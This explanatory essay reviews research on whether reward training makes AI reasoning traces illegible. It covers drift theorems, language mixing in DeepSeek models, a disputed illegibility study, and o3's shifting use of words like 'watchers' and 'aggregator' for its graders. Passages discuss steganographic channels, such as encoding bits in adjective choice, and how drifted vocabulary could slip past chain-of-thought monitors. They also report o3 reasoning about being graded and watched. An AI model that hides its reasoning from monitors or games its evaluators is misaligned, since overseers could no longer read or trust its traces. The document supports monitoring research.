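Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that reward training permits unlimited drift. They represent a training run as any series of models in which the average reward never falls. Their proof uses a policy that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. They mix this policy with the starting model in increasing proportions. The average reward never falls, because the added policy always gives the best answer. When that policy makes up 90% of the mixture, almost every human text has a tenth of its former probability,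 which raises its negative log-probability by about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At 99.9% the increase is 6.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the proportion approaches 100%.

This confirms that the reward does not rule out extreme drift. It doesn't show that a real run would drift that far, because the proof can choose any model with a high enough reward, while the policy gradient moves in small steps from the starting model.

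According to the second theorem, supervised training keeps drift below a finite limit. The theorem defines a training run as a series of models, each at least as good as the one before at predicting the training examples. This limits drift because a model that gave almost no probability to some human text would predict the examples badly, provided they sometimes include such text. The limit depends on how closely the examples resemble human writing, and it may be enormous. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reward-trained one.

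The third theorem has the most worrying interpretation. For any cap on drift, some model beyond the cap earns more reward than any model within it, because the highest reward comes from giving the single best answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, and a model that never gives them has infinite drift by the definition. Sullivan and Koller conclude that it may not be possible to make traces easier to monitor without harming performance on the most advanced tasks. They connect this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that mixed languages in its traces, because a reward for keeping to one language reduced performance.

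### Does capping drift make traces less readable?

A small example separates the theorem from this conclusion. Suppose people write sound working for a sum but then slip when they write down the result, so that they give the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. A model writes exactly the same traces and gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is:

½ ln( 0.5 / 0.99 ) + ½ ln( 0.5 / 0.01 ) ≈ 1.61 nats

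If it improves to 99.9%, the drift rises to 2.76 nats. Every further tenfold cut in errors adds about 1.15 nats. A cap of 2 nats would therefore keep the model from reaching 99.9%, even though the wording of the traces has not changed.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They agree that the drift can come entirely from changes in the answers, but argue that this is still language drift, because a trace's meaning has changed if it now leads to a different answer. Their example is a problem so hard that people usually reason their way to a wrong answer. If a model writes the same faulty reasoning and then gives the right answer, it must be interpreting the words differently than people do.

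The reply works for that case but not for the sum, where the working already supported the right answer and the model just stopped making slips. The model then follows the ordinary meaning of the trace more faithfully than people did.

A model can also solve the hard problem by writing better reasoning in plain English. Suppose people write the correct argument 1% of the time and a particular faulty argument 99% of the time, and the model reverses these proportions. Its drift is about 4.5 nats, but anyone who can follow the correct argument when a person writes it can also follow it when the model does.

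So the theorem shows that a model can't both match people's whole distribution of answers and be right more often than they are. It doesn't involve legibility, so it doesn't prove that more reward requires less legible traces. As Sullivan and Koller point out, it also doesn't determine how much reward a model would lose under a given cap, because that depends on the task.

Yu and colleagues found that adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the reward for correct answers improved both properties and left accuracy about the same. Their models were small and their tasks were puzzles, so harder tasks may still require a trade-off between these properties and accuracy.

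### The experiment with school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller then compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions. They used three base models, which have learned only to continue text: a Llama and a Gemma with about 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen with 1.5 billion. For each model, they ran supervised training on the worked solutions and, separately, used DAPO for reward training on the final answers. They repeated each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

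To test legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and had three other small models guess the answer from what remained. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

A negative gap in the table means readers guessed less well from reward-trained traces than from supervised ones. Each gap summarises all ten cut-off points as the area under a curve. For the matched-accuracy rows, Sullivan and Koller chose versions of the models that solved about the same share of problems.

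| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Gap with outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gap with outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap with sister runs as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Gap with sister runs as readers, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

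Reward training left Llama's and Gemma's traces less legible than supervised training did, while Qwen's were about equally legible either way. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models were using their traces. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell by about 0.6 in the reward-trained Llama runs and 0.9 in the Qwen runs.

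The drift was mild. In one problem, a $100 grooming session for a dog is discounted by 30%. A reward-trained Llama model wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, subtracted $30, and concluded that the grooming cost $70. In another trace, it subtracted 2 jewels from 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A Gemma model had to add Lily's 50 friends to Amy's 70. It wrote that "Lily's total friends" came to 50 + 50 = 100 and then added 20, which gives the correct total of 120 under the wrong label. People can follow all three traces, but the words no longer quite match the quantities. These may be early signs of semantic drift, or mistakes that very small models make anyway.

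Part of the gap may also come from how soon each model starts calculating. The worked solutions in GSM8K are brief, and models trained on them start calculating almost at once. The reward-trained Llama often restated the facts first, such as that there were eight customers on Tuesday and that three of them bought one DVD each. Half of such a trace reveals less about the answer than half of a brief one, even if both are equally clear when complete. Sullivan and Koller measured legibility only after training, so the results don't show whether reward made the traces worse than the base model's or copying tidy solutions made the supervised ones better.

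In the last two rows of the table, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at guessing each other's answers than supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, which is what neutral drift should produce. They warn that even a model trained on the same data might not be able to monitor another's traces.

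The evidence that the reward-trained runs drifted in separate directions is only suggestive. The supervised runs all copied the same solutions, so one would expect them to read each other's traces well. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was smaller with sister runs than with outside readers, which could mean that the reward-trained runs shared some of their drift. This comparison is only rough because the two tests used different readers and instructions.

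### New tasks as a cause of drift

To explain Qwen's result, Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that new ways of using language may arise as a side effect when a model has to discover new behaviour. If the base model can already do the task, reward training mainly has to make its existing behaviour more reliable, so its language can stay as it was.

They judged novelty by what the models could do before training. After answering a question, a base model goes on to invent another question and answer that too. The scoring program graded the last answer, so a model could solve a problem and still get no credit. Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases of this kind, and its last answer was right in another 20% of all cases. Roughly two thirds of its later improvement could therefore have come from learning to stop after the first answer. The corresponding figures were 6% and 2% for Llama and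 2% and 1% for Gemma, so those two had much more to learn.

The hypothesis fits these results, but only three models support it, and Qwen differed from the other two in more than the novelty of the task. It was also larger, came from a different developer and was far better at mathematics from the start, any of which might have kept its traces clear. Gemma fits less neatly, because the task was newest to it, yet its traces lost less legibility than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for the reward to change its weights much. If so, drift would be greatest on tasks that are new to a model but not too hard for it to learn.

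The researchers note several limits. Resource constraints kept them to small models, which can learn only easy datasets, and GSM8K was the only suitable one they found. The drift they observed falls well short of the illegible passages in some frontier models' traces, and they haven't yet tested the third theorem experimentally. A better test of the novelty hypothesis would be to train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks and measure its traces before and after, so that differences between model families couldn't explain the result.

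## Mixed languages and illegible passages in reasoning traces

Sullivan and Koller saw only mild drift in small models trained on school mathematics. Larger models have produced much stranger traces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, sometimes switched between English and Chinese while working on a problem. Later that year a study reported passages of gibberish from its successor, R1, but much of it seems to have come from how one company ran the model.

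### A model with no examples to copy

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of both models. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a base model trained to continue text, much of it English or Chinese, and skipped the usual supervised training on worked solutions. It rewarded the model equally for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better methods. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were often hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

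This training did include a KL penalty, with β at 0.001. But every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the run, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty could slow the model's drift, but it didn't keep the model close to the language it started with.

For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

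R = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the trace earns up to 1 more, in proportion to how much of it is in English, the target language. A correct answer after a trace that is 80% English earns 1.8, and a wrong answer after an all-English trace earns 1, so correctness still matters more.

The language reward has the most influence on questions the model has already mastered, because GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, but eight traces are entirely in English and the other eight are 98% English. The average language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the first eight attempts score +1 after this scaling and the others score −1. Right and wrong answers would get those same scores if the group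 were split evenly between them and every trace had the same proportion of English. Once the model always answers a question correctly, a trace that is 2% foreign can therefore be penalized as much as a wrong answer was before.

Like the fluency reward in the translation game, this reward doesn't protect meaning, and even English words in random order would earn full marks.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance, a reduction that Sullivan and Koller cite in support of their third theorem. The evidence is weak. The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model instead of R1 itself. Without the reward, this model increasingly mixed languages as training went on, while with the reward its language stayed consistent. With the reward, its mathematics results were about the same and its coding results were slightly worse. If the counting program treated variable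 names as foreign words, the reward would also have discouraged the model from writing code in its traces, which might explain the difference in coding results.

### Is switching languages a kind of drift?

Bilingual people often alternate between languages, which linguists call code-switching, and reasoning models can do something similar. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. In its trace, the model calculates in English that the least common multiple is 60, writes in Chinese that the next multiple, 120, is over 100, and gives the answer, 1, in English.

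The Chinese sentences in this trace have their ordinary meanings, and a bilingual reader or a translation program can translate them, so this is neither an invented code nor semantic drift. It can still be drift in form, because mixing increased during reward training in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and people presumably don't often change language partway through a worked solution. People also tend to code-switch with listeners who know both languages, but someone who asks a model a question in English may not read Chinese.

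Besides reward, copying another model's output can lead a model to mix languages. Wang and colleagues compared three models with versions retrained to copy R1's output, without reward training of their own. All three retrained versions mixed languages more than the originals did. For the largest, the average mixing score rose from 0.07 to 0.23. On English questions, neither the originals nor the retrained versions scored above 0.02.

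The score is the entropy of the languages used, which is zero when every line is in the same language and grows as the lines spread over more languages. It is a rough measure. Wang and colleagues describe calculating it from the average over all traces, so a model that wrote half its traces in Hindi and half in English would score as high as one that switched within every trace. The score also ignores the language of the question, so a model that answered every Hindi question with purely English reasoning would score zero.

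### When mixing helps

Mixing also increases with difficulty. For the largest copy of R1, the score was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Some of this increase may come from formulas, whose language a program can't easily identify. But if harder questions produce more mixing, mixed traces will end in wrong answers more often even if the mixing does no harm. This may be why an earlier study of logic puzzles, which Wang and colleagues cite, found higher accuracy in responses without mixing.

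They avoided this problem by blocking every token from the ruled-out scripts while a model wrote its trace, then letting it write its answer freely. In the puzzles, each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The table gives average accuracy for three copies of R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters.

| Language of the question | Any script | Own script only | Latin only | Chinese only | Latin and Chinese |
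|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |

Keeping the models to the script of the question made almost no difference for questions in English, French or Chinese. Any mixing of scripts on these questions was incidental. But forcing the models to solve English problems in Chinese lowered their scores by 26 points.

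For questions in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, the models did much better when reasoning in Latin script, which in practice probably meant English. The benefit seems to come from using a language the model reasons well in, because allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing Latin alone. In the one large exception, the 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of Arabic questions right when it could use Arabic and Chinese characters together, compared with 49% in Latin script. Neither of the other two models showed a comparable gain.

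On Hindi questions, the models scored 24 points lower when they could choose their script than when they had to use Latin script throughout, so their mixing was not well tuned for getting right answers. But these models had picked up their habits by copying, so the result is weak evidence about which habits a reward would have selected.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, deliberately mixed languages in reasoning traces. They noticed that models reasoning in English about Korean questions often mistranslated them and gradually drifted from the original wording, while models reasoning in Korean reasoned less well. They therefore had a larger model write traces mostly in English but with names, quotations and key terms in Korean, and discarded any trace with less than 5% or more than 20% Korean characters. They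 then trained two smaller models on traces of each kind.

| Model and test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Korean language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma, competition mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana, Korean language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana, competition mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
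| Kanana, general knowledge and reasoning | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

Mixed traces did best in five of the six comparisons, although the advantage was under one point in two of them and each score comes from a single evaluation. The gains on Korean language and culture fit the explanation that some Korean terms lose their meaning in translation. Son and colleagues planned the mixing and taught it by supervised training, so their results don't show that R1-Zero's switches between English and Chinese were useful.

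### Illegible traces in fourteen models

Text that makes no sense in any language would be stronger evidence of a private code than a switch to Chinese. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose reported such text from R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ. One R1 trace included the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The models' final answers were perfectly coherent.

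Jose tested 14 models. For R1, he used 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder, and collected three traces per question. GPT-4o then scored the traces for legibility, with higher scores meaning less legible text. R1 averaged 4.3, and Jose reported that 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. Claude models produced notably more legible traces. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible traces, and harder questions also led to less legible traces.

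Cutting traces off where they became hard to read lowered accuracy by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible text helped. According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post about attempts to reproduce Jose's findings, this test used QwQ.

The cut removes everything after the first illegible passage, including any clear reasoning, so performance could drop simply because the reasoning was stopped early. A more informative comparison would cut equally long pieces from legible traces on equally hard questions, or remove only the illegible passages.

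The possible causes the paper discusses all lie in the model. They include leftover text from training, other side effects of training, and steganography, which means hiding information in text that looks innocent.

### The same model on another host

R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Jose had sent his questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models, and one of those companies, Targon, had answered them. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reports that in the writer's extensive use of R1, its traces were fluent even on long, hard problems. On badly configured hosts, however, R1 sometimes lapsed into "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words and fragments that looks almost random.

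To check this, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using R1 hosted by Novita, which worked reliably. Targon no longer offered the model, and responses from Microsoft's Azure often had no final answer, apparently because the model had run out of space while still reasoning. The table compares the Novita results with Jose's original data. The shares of high scores for Targon are nostalgebraist's calculations from that data and differ somewhat from those in Jose's paper.

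| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita trace scored above 5, and GPT-4o described even those that scored 5 as moderately legible. The problems it listed were repetition and complicated chemical names, not gibberish.

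The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's setup was at fault rather than Novita's. Novita's R1 wrote more legible traces and also did better on the graduate-level science questions. A faulty setup might make a model write more clearly by accident, but it is unlikely to make it better at science as well. Jose had remembered that the hosts with legible traces ran R1 at reduced numerical precision, which would have made them less faithful to the original model, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit precision.

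With only a few hundred traces per host, the four-point rise in correct answers could be chance, but the fall of more than eleven points in wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance. The difference was largest on questions whose original traces had averaged 7 or more, where wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Part of that drop would probably have appeared in any re-run, even on Targon, because choosing the worst traces also selects for bad luck. The overall averages don't have this selection effect.

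*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a second failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result. This attempt also used Novita, so it adds no evidence from another host. It did rule out a change in the grader as the reason for the failure, because GPT-4o gave Jose's original traces largely the same scores as before.

The re-runs leave some questions open. nostalgebraist writes that bad hosting can garble answers as well as traces, but this doesn't explain why the final answers in Jose's data were coherent. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so there is no official version to compare with. Neither re-run covered R1-Zero, the model trained with the least pressure to write readably.

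### What Jose conceded and what he defends

Jose replied that the re-run was convincing, that bad hosting had contaminated his results, and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested the model's capability on each host instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He also said that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

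He still defends the results suggesting that models get some use out of illegible text. He also thought, without being confident, that the QwQ results depended less on the host. The second re-run supports this view, since QwQ's traces were at least as illegible as before.

nostalgebraist took the accuracy results as evidence that Targon's illegible text hadn't helped R1 reach the right answer. Jose objected that illegible text might help a model, but less than legible reasoning would have. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right if it stops where its trace becomes illegible, 50% if it continues illegibly and 70% if it writes clearly throughout. The illegible text is then useful compared with stopping, but harmful compared with clear writing. nostalgebraist agreed and had meant only the comparison with clear writing. The post didn't test whether Targon's illegible text was better than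 stopping, but nostalgebraist suspects it wasn't.

Jose points out that even the weaker kind of usefulness would be a concern, because a model could then reason with text that people can't monitor. In another test, he collected 100 traces for each of 100 questions and compared legibility with correctness. The two were barely correlated overall, but on many individual questions the correlation was noticeable, with more legible traces being correct more often on some and less often on others. The overall result is consistent with most illegible text being harmless filler. The results for individual questions are harder to interpret, because about five in 100 would show a "significant" correlation by chance.

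### What a legibility score measures

Even a reproducible score like QwQ's doesn't necessarily measure gibberish. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* examined what raised the illegibility scores that GPT-4o assigned. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score high. But a second model translated a sample of the foreign-language passages, judged them in context, and found almost all of them coherent. Traces full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe I" also tended to be scored as less legible, although a reader can easily follow a model that is changing its mind. Scores differed considerably when other models graded the same traces with the same instructions.

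This weakens the 53% result further. If passages sometimes crossed the grader's threshold because QwQ had switched to Chinese or started to reconsider, the test removed ordinary reasoning, and we would expect accuracy to fall.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that avoids some of these problems. A model grades each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided) and for coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The grader is instructed not to lower the legibility score for confused or mistaken reasoning. The measure uses only hard questions that the model being tested answered correctly, so that low scores don't simply reflect its inability to answer them.

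Under its language rule, a trace entirely in a different language from the question scores 0 for legibility, the same as gibberish. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked in English for the longest side of a right-angled triangle and finds it with a complete and correct argument in German, so the trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Emmons and colleagues chose this rule because they think a monitor should flag any unexpected change of language, though they acknowledge that the rule may not suit tasks such as translation.

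The rule would also give 0 to an English trace for a Hindi question, the combination that improved accuracy so much in the script experiment. The coverage score helps separate such traces from gibberish, which gets 0 on both scales. But an invented code that the grader couldn't decode would also get 0 on both, so the measure can't distinguish such a code from noise.

On this measure, all five models that Emmons and colleagues tested averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility. R1 averaged 99.2%, although it occasionally switched to Chinese. Leaving out wrong answers doesn't seem to fully explain the difference from Jose's results. In his R1 data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces led to wrong answers, but the other 18 made up about a tenth of the traces that weren't wrong. If a tenth of R1's traces scored at most half the maximum, its average couldn't be above 95%. The two studies used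 different sets of questions, but R1's high average is further evidence that it normally writes readable traces.

The grader reliably noticed when the researchers deliberately encoded a trace or replaced its words with nonsense. These changes are conspicuous, so the test doesn't show that the grader would notice a familiar word used with a new meaning. Another approach is to measure what a reader can do with a trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue for judging traces by how well they work for weaker models, since developers often use such models as monitors or train them on the traces. Sullivan and Koller's partial-trace test follows a similar idea.

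### Before calling a passage a code

One commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* suggested that the illegible text has its own structure, which people could learn. The re-run makes this unlikely for Targon's R1, but months passed before anyone published it. Running the same model on a second host and comparing its accuracy on a standard test would have revealed the problem at the start.

If a passage is still strange on a reliable host, the next step is to translate any foreign words and have another grader read the result, preferably a person who knows the subject. An organic chemist may understand a trace that looks like noise to everyone else. Comparing traces on equally hard questions then helps to distinguish illegible reasoning from a model that is merely struggling.

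A passage that passes all these checks could still be filler. Researchers could test whether it carries information by adapting the listening test of Lowe and colleagues, swapping in a similar-looking passage from another trace. Finding the same strange expression in similar situations across many traces would also help, since a code needs signals with stable meanings. None of the R1 evidence comes close to meeting these standards. OpenAI's o3 is a better candidate because OpenAI runs the model itself and the model's odd phrases consist largely of ordinary English words that recur.

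## Familiar words with new meanings, and whether drift is the default

The best evidence that a large model's language can drift while remaining mostly readable English comes from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared checkpoints of o3, copies of the model saved at successive points in its training. They mainly studied how the model reasoned about being graded, but they also found that a few familiar words became more common in its traces and came to refer to different things.

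### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

The checkpoints come from reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at five invented scenarios. In one, the model has to fix software, although the task is impossible. In another, it plays a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The other player is part of that scenario's story, but the model may also reason about a program outside the story that grades it after the test.

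At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often the model used each of four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", for something outside the story. All four words were rare early in training. Later the model used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story, such as whoever or whatever might be checking its behaviour.

The name "Redwood" also seems to have taken on a broader use. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed METR's evaluations to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the model may not have been mistaken about who ran the evaluations, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five o3 scenarios, they found "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

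The word counts fit semantic drift, but a change of topic could produce the same pattern, because the model also reasoned more about grading and oversight as training went on. Suppose it uses "scoreboard" in 1% of its mentions of an outside grader and 1% of its mentions of the points in a game. At an early checkpoint, 100 mentions of a grader and 400 mentions of points give five uses of "scoreboard", of which one, or 20%, refers to the grader. If mentions of a grader then rise to 1,600 while mentions of points stay at 400, there are 20 uses, of which 16, or 80%, refer to the grader. The word is now four times as common and usually refers to the grader instead of points, even though the model chooses its words exactly as before.

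This may explain much of the result for "reward", since machine-learning researchers also use that word for a training signal. The result for "aggregator" is more convincing, because few people would call a hidden grader that. A better test would find every mention of an outside grader at each checkpoint and count which words the model uses for it. If the model replaced "grader" with "aggregator", its usage would have changed, regardless of which topics it discussed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya read many traces by hand and state that the meanings did change, which is some evidence that topic isn't the whole explanation.

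### Why gibberish is easier to find

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these words. They contrast these words with ones like "disclaim" and "overshadows", which stand out in o3's more garbled passages. A program can find words that stand out by comparing a trace with ordinary text. For example, *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, an October 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, cites a finding that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces on science questions as in human text.

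Frequency alone is less useful for a word like "aggregator", which has an ordinary meaning in many technical tasks. Suppose a model has to record data from a factory's sensors, and its trace contains the sentence "The aggregator only checks daily totals." Most readers would take "aggregator" to mean the factory's software. But if the model is using the word for its own grader, the sentence is about how to pass a test. Both interpretations make sense, so readers have no reason to question the one they assumed.

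A reader of the trace has no reference text like the French captions in the translation game, so they have to work out what "aggregator" refers to from the surrounding words, whose meanings may have shifted too. In one trace, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In another, it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that in some scenarios it became difficult to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training.

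### The repetitive filler

o3 is better known for passages that hardly anyone could read. *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* quotes one that runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats similar words more than ten times. It's tempting to treat such passages as a late stage of the same process that changed "watchers", but the two seem to have different causes.

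Schoen now attributes the repetition largely to the safety training that followed the capabilities training, in which OpenAI applied supervised training directly to the traces. Schoen reports that traces from before the safety training contain much less repetition, and compares these earlier traces to private notes whose shorthand has changed over the years until nobody else can read them.

Some of the odd wording appeared before the safety training, though. The examples that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published come from late in the capabilities training, and one already uses "vantage" strangely, in the phrase "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The safety training seems to have made the repetition much worse, but comparing traces from before and after it can't show which part was responsible.

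If Schoen is right, the loops are weak evidence about what rewarding correct answers does by itself. The subtler changes in vocabulary are better evidence, because they happened before anyone trained on the traces for safety.

### Explanations and their predictions

*Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* lists six possible causes of strange wording, which may act together. 1a3orn later argued for another cause, the imitation of human shorthand. The table gives the main prediction of each cause.

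| Explanation | Why the wording appears | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | It does more work in fewer tokens | Removing it lowers accuracy a lot |
| Leftover habits | It happened to accompany successful attempts | Removing it has little or no effect |
| Clearing the context | It puts distance between the model and a failed approach | It comes in long blocks, and removing it lowers accuracy somewhat |
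| Neutral drift | Nothing in the reward favours human wording | Requiring ordinary wording costs no accuracy |
| Imitation of human shorthand | People's rough notes are in the training text | It has human habits and mistakes, and need not save tokens |
| Concealment | It hides the reasoning from people | It is more common where people are likely to check |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase much over training |

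The available evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that models use these words to conceal their reasoning. When o3 worked on science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in human text. In tests of its alignment, where a model would have more reason to hide something, the word was less common, at 6,943 times the human rate. 1a3orn also sees no obvious way for training to produce concealment if the developer doesn't reward or penalise what the trace contains.

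The evidence for imitation comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. 1a3orn gave this model puzzles about the order of events named after animals, and its traces became terser as they went on. It dropped words such as "is" and "are", left out spaces after commas and abbreviated the animals' names. Many of the abbreviations saved no tokens. "Dog" is one token, for example, while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 written out in full. This counts against the idea that the model was starting to develop a more efficient language because DeepSeek had penalised long traces in training.

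The model also wrote the Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with the wrong final character, one pronounced the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound and pick the wrong character from the list. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the error from text that people had typed in a hurry.

These details are good evidence of where the style came from, but they don't show why it became common. A length penalty could still favour a terse human style that saves tokens overall, even if some of its abbreviations don't. Shorthand imitated from people can also be hard to read, just as another person's notes can be.

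Leftover habits are harder to separate from useful ones. In a comment on the typology, Jose suggested that the odd words began as leftovers but had become slightly useful, perhaps because each extra word gives the network another round of computation. Jose expected that removing them would lower accuracy slightly, and Schoen agreed. But accuracy could also fall slightly because the shortened trace is unfamiliar to the network, so it would be hard to tell from the removal test whether the words are slightly useful or only leftovers.

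If drift is neutral, developers should be able to insist on ordinary wording without hurting performance. 1a3orn doubts that drift explains everything, because insisting on ordinary wording seems to lower performance somewhat. But the evidence for this is thin, since DeepSeek's test of its language reward showed only a slight loss.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for "watchers". Compression might, if the model benefits from using one word for every person or program that could be checking on it. 1a3orn uses the word to illustrate how a new language could begin, with a few words used in slightly unusual ways and more added as training continues. Two commenters took it more literally; one pointed out that anyone who had to write down their thoughts would consider that somebody might read them, and that "watchers" is a natural enough word for such readers. Replacing "watchers" with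 "graders" in saved traces and checking whether the model acts differently would at least test whether the choice of word matters.

Another commenter on the essay worried about a channel that no reader would notice. A model could write that it needs a firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart plan. Choosing among eight adjectives can carry three bits, and a long trace contains many such choices. 1a3orn replied that these adjectives already differ in meaning, so a model has good reason to use those differences instead of attaching unrelated meanings. Researchers have also found that models are bad at reasoning in hidden codes even when trained to do it. The reply is a reason to think an elaborate private code is less likely, but it doesn't apply to a single word whose use slowly widens.

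### The case that drift is the default

Schoen argues that outcome-based training causes semantic drift by default, unless the developer does something to prevent it. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, who re-ran the R1 experiment, disagree. They think the reward does little to determine a model's wording, so legibility depends on the text the model starts from and the details of its training. They regard o3 as an outlier.

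The two sides disagree less than their argument sometimes suggests. 1a3orn expects models to develop some jargon, but says that bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a new language in five minutes. Schoen answers that nobody was predicting a language built from nothing, and that the concern is that if enough words change their meanings, people could no longer use the trace to notice a model misbehaving. Schoen also thinks that easy countermeasures probably exist, but doubts that developers will be disciplined about using them.

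Schoen's best evidence is the change between checkpoints of o3 on the same set of scenarios, which differences between developers can't explain. Other companies have reported problems too. DeepSeek took steps to make R1's traces more readable than R1-Zero's, and Meta found that gibberish could increase late in training. Sullivan and Koller describe drift as a growing problem across frontier models, and write that users struggle with AI agents' unusual constructions and vocabulary.

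### The case that o3 is an outlier

The best evidence against drift being the default is that so many models write readable traces. nostalgebraist has read traces from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other developers, and has found none nearly as strange as o3's. nostalgebraist finds o3's traces unusually hard to follow, including those from before safety training. Some of the other models are more capable than o3 or probably received more reward training. If reward training alone made traces strange, we would expect at least some of those models to write traces as strange as o3's.

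R1-Zero is a useful comparison because DeepSeek trained it with a simple recipe and did little to keep its reasoning readable. nostalgebraist's impression is that even R1-Zero's traces are more legible than o3's. On this view, a developer would end up with traces like o3's only by making an unusual mistake or starting from unusual text.

Schoen objects that this relies heavily on one person's reading. The criticism is fair, although the high legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues measured for five models support the same conclusion as that reading. But neither an informal reading nor a legibility score would be likely to catch the word "aggregator" being used to mean a grader. Most of the evidence that o3 is an outlier therefore concerns visibly strange text, while Schoen's main claim is about changes of meaning in text that looks normal.

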